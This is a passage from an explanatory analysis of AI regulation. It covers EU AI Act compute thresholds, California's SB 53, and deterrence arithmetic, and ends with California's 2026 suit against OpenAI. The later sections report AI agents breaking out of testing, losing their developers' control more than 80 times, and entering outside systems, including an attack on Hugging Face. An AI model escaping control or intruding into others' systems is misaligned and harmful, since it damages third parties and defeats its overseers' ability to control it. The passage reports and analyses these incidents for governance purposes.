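The detection rate is hardest to estimate for unreported incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI companies have often disclosed breakouts by their agents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers found them. Outsiders therefore catch some incidents, but nobody can calculate what share they catch without knowing how many remain hidden.

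The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In urgent cases it can act sooner and keep a model off the market if there appears to be an infringement and a risk of serious damage. By October it was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies to questions it had sent in late August, but Arab48 stresses that receiving these questions doesn't mean a company has broken the law.

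A model's release date is another bright line that affects who can face a fine this year. According to the European Commission, the Act's duties apply from 2 August 2027 to general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025. Two equally capable models released on 1 and 3 August 2025 therefore have compliance dates two years apart.

### Who can move a line

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, a legal measure it adopts itself under a power the AI Act gives it. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and they can extend that period by another three.

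An earlier version of California's bill would have given the Attorney General a similar power, to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Legislators replaced it with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology to the legislature. A change may now be politically easier, since OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August 2026 to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

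In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the European threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would pass it in the coming months. The Commission had the power to update the threshold, and experts and EU governments had urged it to, but it had not committed to doing so.

The Commission would also have to decide which way to move the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that better methods are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months, so a threshold meant to keep catching the same level of capability would have to halve in that time. But the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year until May 2024, so a threshold meant to follow the frontier would have to rise. If both trends continued, a threshold of 10^25 would have to fall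 to about 4 × 10^24 after a year for the first purpose, or rise to 4 or 5 × 10^25 for the second. Those values are at least ten times apart, so regulators have to choose a purpose before they can say whether a threshold is out of date.

Developers have good reasons to want a fixed line. A training run takes months to plan, and a company that designed one to use 0.9 × 10^25 operations would unexpectedly be over the line if regulators lowered it below that level halfway through. Regulators can give notice, but the line becomes too high during the notice period. At the nine-month rate, a line that follows the evidence with a one-year delay is about 2.5 times too high, and one with a two-year delay is 6.3 times too high. If 100 models were spread evenly across the four tenfold ranges from 10^23 to 10^27, as in the earlier example, about 10 of them would fall between the delayed line and the up-to-date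 one with a one-year delay, and about 20 with a two-year delay.

A legislature could get much of both benefits by writing a schedule into the law. The line might fall by a fixed percentage every January unless the regulator published a reason to stop it, and developers would know the figures years in advance. The forecast behind the schedule could be wrong. If lawmakers assumed that methods double in efficiency every nine months and the true period was six, the line would be four times too high after three years, though a line that never moved would be 64 times too high. A falling schedule suits only a law that targets a fixed level of ability.

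A power like the one California removed lets an official move a line quickly, but the official may do so under pressure, and companies have more to gain from lobbying one official than from lobbying a legislature. It would help to require the official to publish the evidence for each change and to explain any decision to leave the line unchanged.

### California's suit against OpenAI

When a bright-line rule misses a case, a state can still sue under older, broader laws. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. Reuters calls it the first suit by a state over these attacks.

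The front page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The first claim is that OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models and that it let agents enter other organisations' systems. The second is that its unsafe testing harms the community. Both laws are standards that predate frontier AI, so the Attorney General doesn't have to prove that a model used more than 10^26 operations or that anybody was hurt.

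The complaint accuses OpenAI of missing or ignoring signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state says OpenAI has refused to give details of all of them and answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages.

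No court has ruled on any of this. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI said the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. Several rivals' models broke into outside systems in 2026, so its complaint has some basis. Bonta could answer that the scale of the attack and OpenAI's public assurances set its case apart. A prosecutor can choose which companies to sue, but a bright-line reporting rule would have treated them all alike.

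The size of any penalty depends on what counts as a violation. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control against the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. If it instead counted each misled user, and there were 400,000, the total for a single defendant would be $1 billion.

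The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. A company that gets caught would then lose its gain as well as paying the fine, so deterrence would require *p* to exceed *G*/(*F* + *G*). For a $500,000 gain and a $1 million penalty, the necessary chance of detection drops from 50 to 33 percent. For a $50 million gain and the same penalty, it is still 98 percent, so taking back profits can't make up for a small fine when detection is uncertain.

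Compute could still matter in a case like this. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that courts might use training compute as one sign that harm was foreseeable, and the complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". A judge could weigh the size of the training run alongside test results and staff warnings, without deciding the case on whether the run exceeded 10^26. But the ruling would come after the attack, and other developers would have to wait for it to learn what the law had required of them.
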